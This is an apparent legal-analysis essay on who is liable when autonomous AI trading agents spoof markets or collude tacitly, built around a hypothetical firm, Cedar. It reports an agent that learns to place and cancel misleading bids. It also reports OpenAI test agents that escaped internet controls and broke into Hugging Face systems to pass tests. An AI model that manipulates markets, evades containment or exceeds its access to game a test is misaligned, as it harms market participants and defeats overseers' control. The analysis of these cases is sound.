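In earlier cases of spoofing by algorithm, a person intended the manipulation. A jury convicted the futures trader Michael Coscia in 2015, in the first criminal trial for spoofing, after his programmer testified that Coscia had wanted software that would act "like a decoy". Cedar's files contain no such request. Ropes & Gray's *Enforcement attorneys analyze AI's impact on financial markets and trading regulation* (2026) identifies the same difficulty under Section 10(b) and the wire fraud statute when an algorithm develops the pattern by itself.

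A Singapore contract case, *Quoine v B2C2* (2020), raised a similar question about whose state of mind counts when software trades. After a fault on a crypto exchange, trading software sold ether at about 250 times the market price, and the exchange reversed the trades. To decide whether the software's owner had knowingly taken advantage of a mistake, the Court of Appeal considered what the programmer had known, because the program did only what he had written. That reasoning would clear Cedar, whose programmers knew nothing about the spoofing. It also fits poorly with an agent that learns its strategy, since nobody wrote that strategy.

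The US case would therefore depend on what Cedar's staff saw. If an engineer noticed during testing that the agent cancelled nearly all its large bids just after the price moved, and released it anyway, a court might find recklessness. If the exchange sent a warning in the third week and Cedar left the agent running, a court could infer intent from then on. Cedar has the best defence to a fraud charge if it never checked, which gives firms a reason not to check. The doctrine of wilful blindness limits this defence, but it applies only to people who strongly suspect the truth and deliberately avoid confirming it.

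The SEC has one fraud provision that might reach a merely careless firm, Section 17(a)(3) of the Securities Act, which requires only negligence. The SEC used it in the dark pool settlements. However, it covers conduct that works as a fraud "upon the purchaser". It might apply here because Cedar's agent sold shares at an inflated price. If the agent had instead used false offers to push the price down and buy cheaply, its victims would have been sellers, and the wording would fit poorly.

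### Two agents and no agreement

Competition law largely doesn't cover Cedar's spoofing, because only one firm was involved. Now suppose Cedar's agent and a rival's each learn to keep a wide gap between their buying and selling prices, as agents in simulated markets have learned to hold back from competing.

Section 1 of the Sherman Act bans a "contract, combination … or conspiracy" that restrains trade. The Supreme Court repeated in *Bell Atlantic v. Twombly* (2007) that parallel conduct alone doesn't violate this ban, even when each firm takes account of the other's likely reaction. Two agents that never exchange a message would therefore probably fall outside it. The Federal Trade Commission can act against "unfair methods of competition" even without an agreement. But in a case against makers of a petrol additive, an appeals court ruled in 1984 that the commission needed evidence such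 as an anticompetitive purpose or the lack of an independent business reason.

Article 101 of the EU's main treaty is somewhat wider, because it covers "concerted practices" as well as agreements. But the EU's Court of Justice has long let firms adapt intelligently to their rivals' conduct, as long as they don't coordinate through contact. The EU can therefore punish manipulation based on its effect, but it can't punish tacit collusion.

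If the two firms chose the same agent because they knew it would avoid competing with itself, the case would instead look like an ordinary agreement carried out by software. If language-model agents negotiated prices in messages without their firms' knowledge, a court would have to decide whether an agent can make an agreement for a firm that never wanted one. Firms already accept contracts that their software makes for them, so a judge might not find it a large step to decide that an agent can.

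Goldstein argues that authorities may need to stop requiring evidence of communication or intent when the traders are algorithms. If algorithms can do the same harm as a human cartel without exchanging messages, the requirement excludes the cases it was meant to catch. Goldstein thinks the argument is even stronger for manipulation, because the simulated price bubbles threaten market stability as well as efficiency.

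This is a good reason for regulators to investigate without waiting for a message, but a weaker reason to punish. A firm can obey a ban on agreements by not making any. It is less clear how it could obey a ban on high profits that result from its rivals' reactions. A judge could hardly order Cedar's agent to ignore the prices that everyone else can see.

### EU law and the effect of an order

Under Article 12 of the EU's Market Abuse Regulation, an order is manipulation if it "gives, or is likely to give, false or misleading signals" about supply, demand or price. The article expressly covers orders that algorithms place and cancel. This type of manipulation does not require intent, and the orders were Cedar's, so Cedar is the obvious party to hold liable. In 2011, under the previous law, the Court of Justice held that a price can be artificial however briefly it lasts.

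A firm can avoid liability by showing that it had legitimate reasons and followed a practice that the national regulator accepts. Regulators have accepted very few practices, and none would cover Cedar's routine. National law must allow fines on companies of at least €15 million or 15% of annual turnover. Regulators consider a firm's degree of responsibility when they set the fine, so Cedar's ignorance could reduce it. Criminal liability under a separate 2014 EU directive still requires intent.

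Even where a rule doesn't require intent, a regulator may still have to prove something very like a plan, though it wouldn't have to find a person who made it. Anyone could have sold to the agent's bids while they were on display, and other traders couldn't have told them apart from genuine bids that are later cancelled. The bids were misleading because the agent would almost never leave them there long enough to trade. To show this, a regulator would look at how often the agent cancelled and what it did on the other side of the market.

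### Who could have known or stopped it?

| Party | What it could have known | What it could have done |
|---|---|---|
| Nora, the principal | Her returns, and her trades if she asked | Ask how the agent made money, or withdraw her funds |
| Cedar, the deploying firm | Every order, cancellation and test result | Change the reward, restrict cancellations, switch the agent off |
| The model's developer | How the model behaves in its own tests | Test for manipulation, warn customers, change the model |
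| The exchange, the venue operator | All orders on its venue, but not how Cedar trained the agent | Spot the pattern, demand an explanation, suspend Cedar |

Cedar is the best candidate for liability. It chose the agent's reward, could see its orders, and could have stopped it at any time. Nora received most of the profit, which is a reason to make her give it back but not to punish her.

Nora's position changes if she connects her own agent to a retail broker, because she is then both principal and deployer. According to LexBlog, Robinhood's terms suggest that the customer is responsible even for the agent's civil, regulatory or criminal violations. But those terms don't stop a regulator from pursuing someone else.

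The law could treat whoever supplies such an agent as an investment adviser, who owes clients a duty of care. LexBlog asks whether the adviser would be the agent's developer, the platform that deploys it, or the firm that licenses it to users. The SEC may end up answering case by case, which Joseph Hall, a partner at the law firm Davis Polk, wants to avoid. In a series of articles summarised in Davis Polk's *Agentic AI and securities law* (2026), he calls for "prompt congressional action" instead of the trial and error that regulators used with crypto.

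### The developer's share

US prosecutors failed to convict even a programmer who had dealt directly with a spoofer. Jitesh Thakkar, whose company had written custom software for the futures trader Navinder Sarao, went on trial in 2019. The judge acquitted Thakkar of conspiracy, the jury could not agree on the other charges, and prosecutors dropped them. Convicting the developer of a general-purpose model would probably be harder, because that developer may never have heard of Cedar.

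Civil law is changing faster. Since 1 January 2026, section 1714.46 of the California Civil Code has barred anyone who "developed, modified, or used" an AI system from defending a claim by saying that the AI caused the harm autonomously. This applies to both Cedar and its supplier, though they can still argue that the harm was unforeseeable or had another cause. The section also creates no new right to sue, so a buyer who overpaid by three cents would need another legal basis for a claim. Published simulations of agents that learn to spoof could help the buyer show that the harm was foreseeable, because they make it harder for a developer to say that nobody expected it.

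An early case that raises a similar question involved hacking rather than trading. In July 2026, AI agents taking part in OpenAI's security tests escaped the controls meant to keep them off the internet and broke into systems at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). The agents were looking for ways to pass the tests, and OpenAI describes their conduct as "dangerous actions that no human directed".

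A non-profit group, Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology, sued OpenAI on 29 September. Relying partly on the California section, it asked the court to bar OpenAI and its agents from accessing computer systems without permission (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI lawsuit asks court to stop its AI agents hacking again*). The group is not asking for damages, and OpenAI calls the case "completely without merit". This appears to be the first public case in which a plaintiff has tried to hold a developer liable for agents that acted against its wishes. Even if the group wins, the ruling may not help much with Cedar, because OpenAI both developed and deployed the agents.

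The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft from US Representatives Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy, would make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026, *The strongest AI bills yet*). As of 4 December it was not law, and most of its measures would take 18 months to start. Representative Lori Trahan has proposed a CLAIM Act that would make it easier for third parties to sue AI developers (Wu, 2026, *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*).

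Developers can fix a fault for every customer at once, which is the best argument for making them liable. But Cedar's developer didn't choose the instruction to maximise profit, and it may not see any live orders. If it had to pay for every distorted price, it might ban trading or charge all its customers for the risk. A narrower rule would make the developer liable for failing to test for known forms of manipulation before selling a model for trading.

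### Duties that need no proof of intent

Regulators can often avoid the question of intent by asking whether a firm had adequate controls. The SEC's Market Access Rule, which Liquidnet broke, applies to brokers that connect to an exchange or a similar venue. These brokers must block orders that exceed preset credit limits or look like mistakes, and must have controls designed to keep trading within the rules. The broker must control these checks itself rather than leave them to a customer or the customer's agent.

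The trading firm Knight Capital paid $12 million in 2013 in the SEC's first case under its market access rule. A faulty program had sent millions of orders in about 45 minutes and cost Knight more than $460 million. The SEC didn't need to show that anyone intended the faulty orders. US brokers also have a general duty to supervise, and the CFTC's Rule 166.3 requires most registered futures firms to supervise their business diligently.

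EU rules are more specific about software. Under Article 17 of MiFID II and the technical standard RTS 6, investment firms must test their trading algorithms before using them, monitor them in real time and review them every year. They must have a kill switch that can cancel all their unexecuted orders at once. Article 48 of MiFID II requires venue operators to be able to slow or halt trading and to give members a place to test their algorithms.

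A credit limit of $1 million would not have stopped Cedar's agent, because 20,000 shares at $20 come to only $400,000. Such limits are meant to prevent ruinous losses, and the agent was making money. A kill switch would have stopped the agent only if someone had known when to press it.

Testing looks more promising. Cedar could run the agent in a simulator where other traders react to displayed orders, then forbid it to cancel any bid for ten seconds. If the large bids disappear, the agent was probably not placing them to buy shares. An honest market maker would also bid for fewer shares under that rule, so Cedar would have to check how sharply the bids fell and whether the agent had been selling at the same time.

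Research systems lack basic safeguards. *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?* (Wang and Saxena, 2026) reviewed 15 academic designs for trading agents built on language models. No paper described a way to halt trading without waiting for the model to respond. Seven projects had released their code, and none of them enforced a position limit or a stop-loss (an automatic sale after a set loss) outside the model. Four of the seven lacked a component that their own paper or documentation described, and in one case the missing component was a risk-control agent.

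None of the seven releases could send an order to a market, so anyone who deployed one would have to add that function and could add limits at the same time. But the most popular design has more than 100,000 stars, or bookmarks, on the code-sharing site GitHub. A firm that copied it without adding controls would find it hard to argue that its supervision was adequate, especially now that the review has listed what is missing.

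Wang and Saxena also simulated what might happen without these controls. Three commercial models each sold an entire position after reading one fake headline. When 400 agents behaved this way, the headline crashed the simulated market in every run. The trading pause that US exchanges use for large stocks never started in the 300 headline runs, but an automatic halt or a hard loss limit outside the model prevented the crash. The experiment concerned panic selling, so it doesn't show that the same controls would stop spoofing.

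Real firms may not be much better prepared. A survey cited by Wang and Saxena found that 72% of US banks lacked kill switches for AI models or procedures for reporting their failures. Meanwhile, Robinhood had more than 150,000 agent accounts by September, about twice as many as in early July.

*The Agentic Regulator* (Kurshan, Balch and Byrd, 2025) proposes software checks at four levels. Modules beside each model would enforce limits within milliseconds, and the firm would run further checks across all its models. Regulators' own agents would search anonymised data from many firms for signs of collusion, and independent auditors would provide outside assurance. The regulators' level addresses a gap, because Cedar can't see whether its agent is working in step with a rival's. But because the data would be anonymised, regulators would need a way to get the firms' names once they found suspicious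 trading.

### What could replace scienter?

A firm could meet all these duties and still have an agent that spoofs. Davis Polk, summarizing another article in the series, quotes Joseph Hall as writing that securities law depends on "pinpointing who decided what, and why". It also quotes him as saying that manipulation doctrine has always assumed an actor "whose intent is to mislead the market".

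After OpenAI agents broke into another company's systems in pursuit of a test score, Joseph Hall asked in *Hugging Face Attack Is A Warning To The Securities Markets* what regulators could do about a similar incident in the markets, and whether anything could substitute for scienter if no person was behind a financial crime. An agent pursuing profit might similarly use stolen information or spread a false rumour.

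At least three standards could replace intent. The mildest is recklessness, judged at the time of deployment. Cedar would be at fault if it released a profit-seeking agent without testing for well-known forms of manipulation, even if nobody foresaw this particular routine. A negligence standard would go further and require Cedar to take reasonable care throughout. Strict liability would make Cedar liable for the effect of its orders, however careful it had been.

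In *Machine Learning, Market Manipulation, and Collusion on Capital Markets*, Azzutti, Ringe and Stiehl (2021) argue for reform. They argue that opaque learning systems can undermine market abuse law because its usual tests, such as intent and causation, assume that someone can explain the conduct. If investigators can't explain why an agent traded, they win fewer cases, which weakens deterrence. A firm might even prefer an opaque system for that reason. This problem is greatest in the US, because European regulators can rely more on the effects of the orders.

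Others hold that existing duties are enough. A firm decides what its agent is rewarded for, where it trades and how much it can lose, and regulators have held firms responsible for their software for years. On this view, nobody needs to establish what an algorithm "meant", because a firm that can't control its agent shouldn't be running it. Jonathan Hall, a member of the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee, discussed the risks of trading agents based on deep learning in his speech *Monsters in the deep?* (2024). He warned that heads of trading would be responsible if anything went wrong, according to Global Trading's article of the same name.

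Supervision duties also have weaknesses. They apply mainly to regulated firms. Regulators can punish a firm for poor controls even when nobody is harmed, but the duties give victims no remedy when the firm's controls were reasonable. Enforcement depends on regulators' willingness to bring technical cases, and the SEC has been bringing fewer of them.

Opponents of strict liability worry that it would punish honest traders. Market makers constantly cancel orders because prices change, and most displayed orders on US exchanges never trade. In experiments by Nandi and colleagues, a detector flagged 15 of 100 sessions by a legitimate large market maker. If the flagged pattern were itself an offence, that firm would have broken the law in each of those sessions. It would probably respond by displaying fewer shares, and ordinary investors would pay more to trade.

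Market makers still operate in the EU under a test based on effects, which partly answers this objection. But EU regulators choose which cases to bring, and presumably prefer those where the trading pattern is hard to explain innocently. A fixed rule applied automatically would be much harsher.

The best compromise may be to treat the profit and the fine separately. Cedar would have to return the $6,000 a day whether or not anyone was at fault, which would remove the reward for not checking what its agent does. A fine would still require recklessness or negligence. Honest market makers would risk losing only the gains from trades that a regulator had shown to be misleading, though they would still have to pay to defend themselves.

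### The Bank of England's warnings

Central bankers have taken up the subject out of concern for financial stability. In *Agents of change*, a speech at the European Central Bank's forum in Sintra on 29 June, Sarah Breeden (2026) said that the acceleration in AI had surprised the Bank of England that spring. Banking Exchange's *Bank of England Warns AI Agents Could Need New Rules* quotes her as saying, "Our frameworks were not built to contemplate autonomous agents". She also doubted that firms could rely on a person to check everything an agent does. Her doubt weakens a common answer to the liability question, which is to make a human approve each trade and then hold that human responsible.

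Breeden's main fear was that many agents would respond to the same signal in the same way at the same time, according to The Next Web's *Bank of England's Breeden warns AI agents could trigger market meltdowns* (2026). Liability rules handle this badly because if 400 agents, each with a different principal, make sales that would be harmless alone, no single agent has caused the crash.

In November, Jonathan Hall warned that autonomous trading agents could behave collusively, amplify volatility and threaten the supply of liquidity (Jakubowski, 2026, *Bank of England warns AI trading agents could amplify market stress*). He was describing risks, and his warning does not change who is liable today.

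### When nobody can find the principal

The discussion so far applies only if investigators can find Cedar. If the agent trades from a wallet whose owner is unknown, the choice between intent, negligence and strict liability hardly matters, because there is nobody to hold liable.

Anonymity also weakens deterrence in a way that larger fines can't easily repair. Over 20 trading days, the routine earns $120,000. To make it unprofitable, the expected fine has to exceed that amount:

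chance of being caught × fine > profit.

A fine of just over $240,000 is enough to deter a named firm that has a 50% chance of being caught. If investigators can trace an anonymous wallet only 2% of the time, the fine has to exceed $6 million, which the owner may not be able to pay.

The Hugging Face incident shows that investigators can reconstruct an attack without identifying the attacker. Hugging Face used AI to analyse more than 17,000 recorded events and work out what had happened, but said in its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) that it did not know which model was behind the attack. OpenAI made the connection from its own records four days later and came forward, which the owner of an anonymous trading agent has no reason to do.

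Responsibility then shifts to companies that investigators can find. The Market Abuse Regulation already requires venue operators, and firms that professionally arrange or execute trades, to detect and report suspicious orders. MiCA, the EU's crypto law, places a similar duty on firms that arrange or execute crypto trades. A regulator that can't find the spoofer can still ask why the exchange let an unidentified customer place and cancel thousands of large orders.

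One way to strengthen this would be to make a venue operator pay for proven manipulation unless it can name the principal. Traders could stay anonymous to one another, but the operator would have to collect their names or risk having to pay. The sealed names described earlier might satisfy this rule without revealing customers' identities to the operator, as long as a court could open them.

Operators would respond by turning away customers whose identity is expensive to check, including some honest ones. They would also have less reason to look for manipulation if they had to pay when they found it. The dark pool cases are also a reason for caution here, because the operators already had a commercial interest in keeping the traders they were meant to police.

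On a blockchain exchange there may be no operator to hold responsible. MiCA excludes services that are fully decentralised and have no intermediary. That leaves the people who wrote the exchange's code, the companies that run its website and the centralised exchanges where traders cash out. LexBlog compares the coming dispute over AI agents to the dispute over whether developers are responsible for what others do with their crypto protocols, which years of litigation did not definitively settle. The centralised exchanges are the most practical target, since many already check their customers' identities, but the money usually reaches them only after the manipulation is over.
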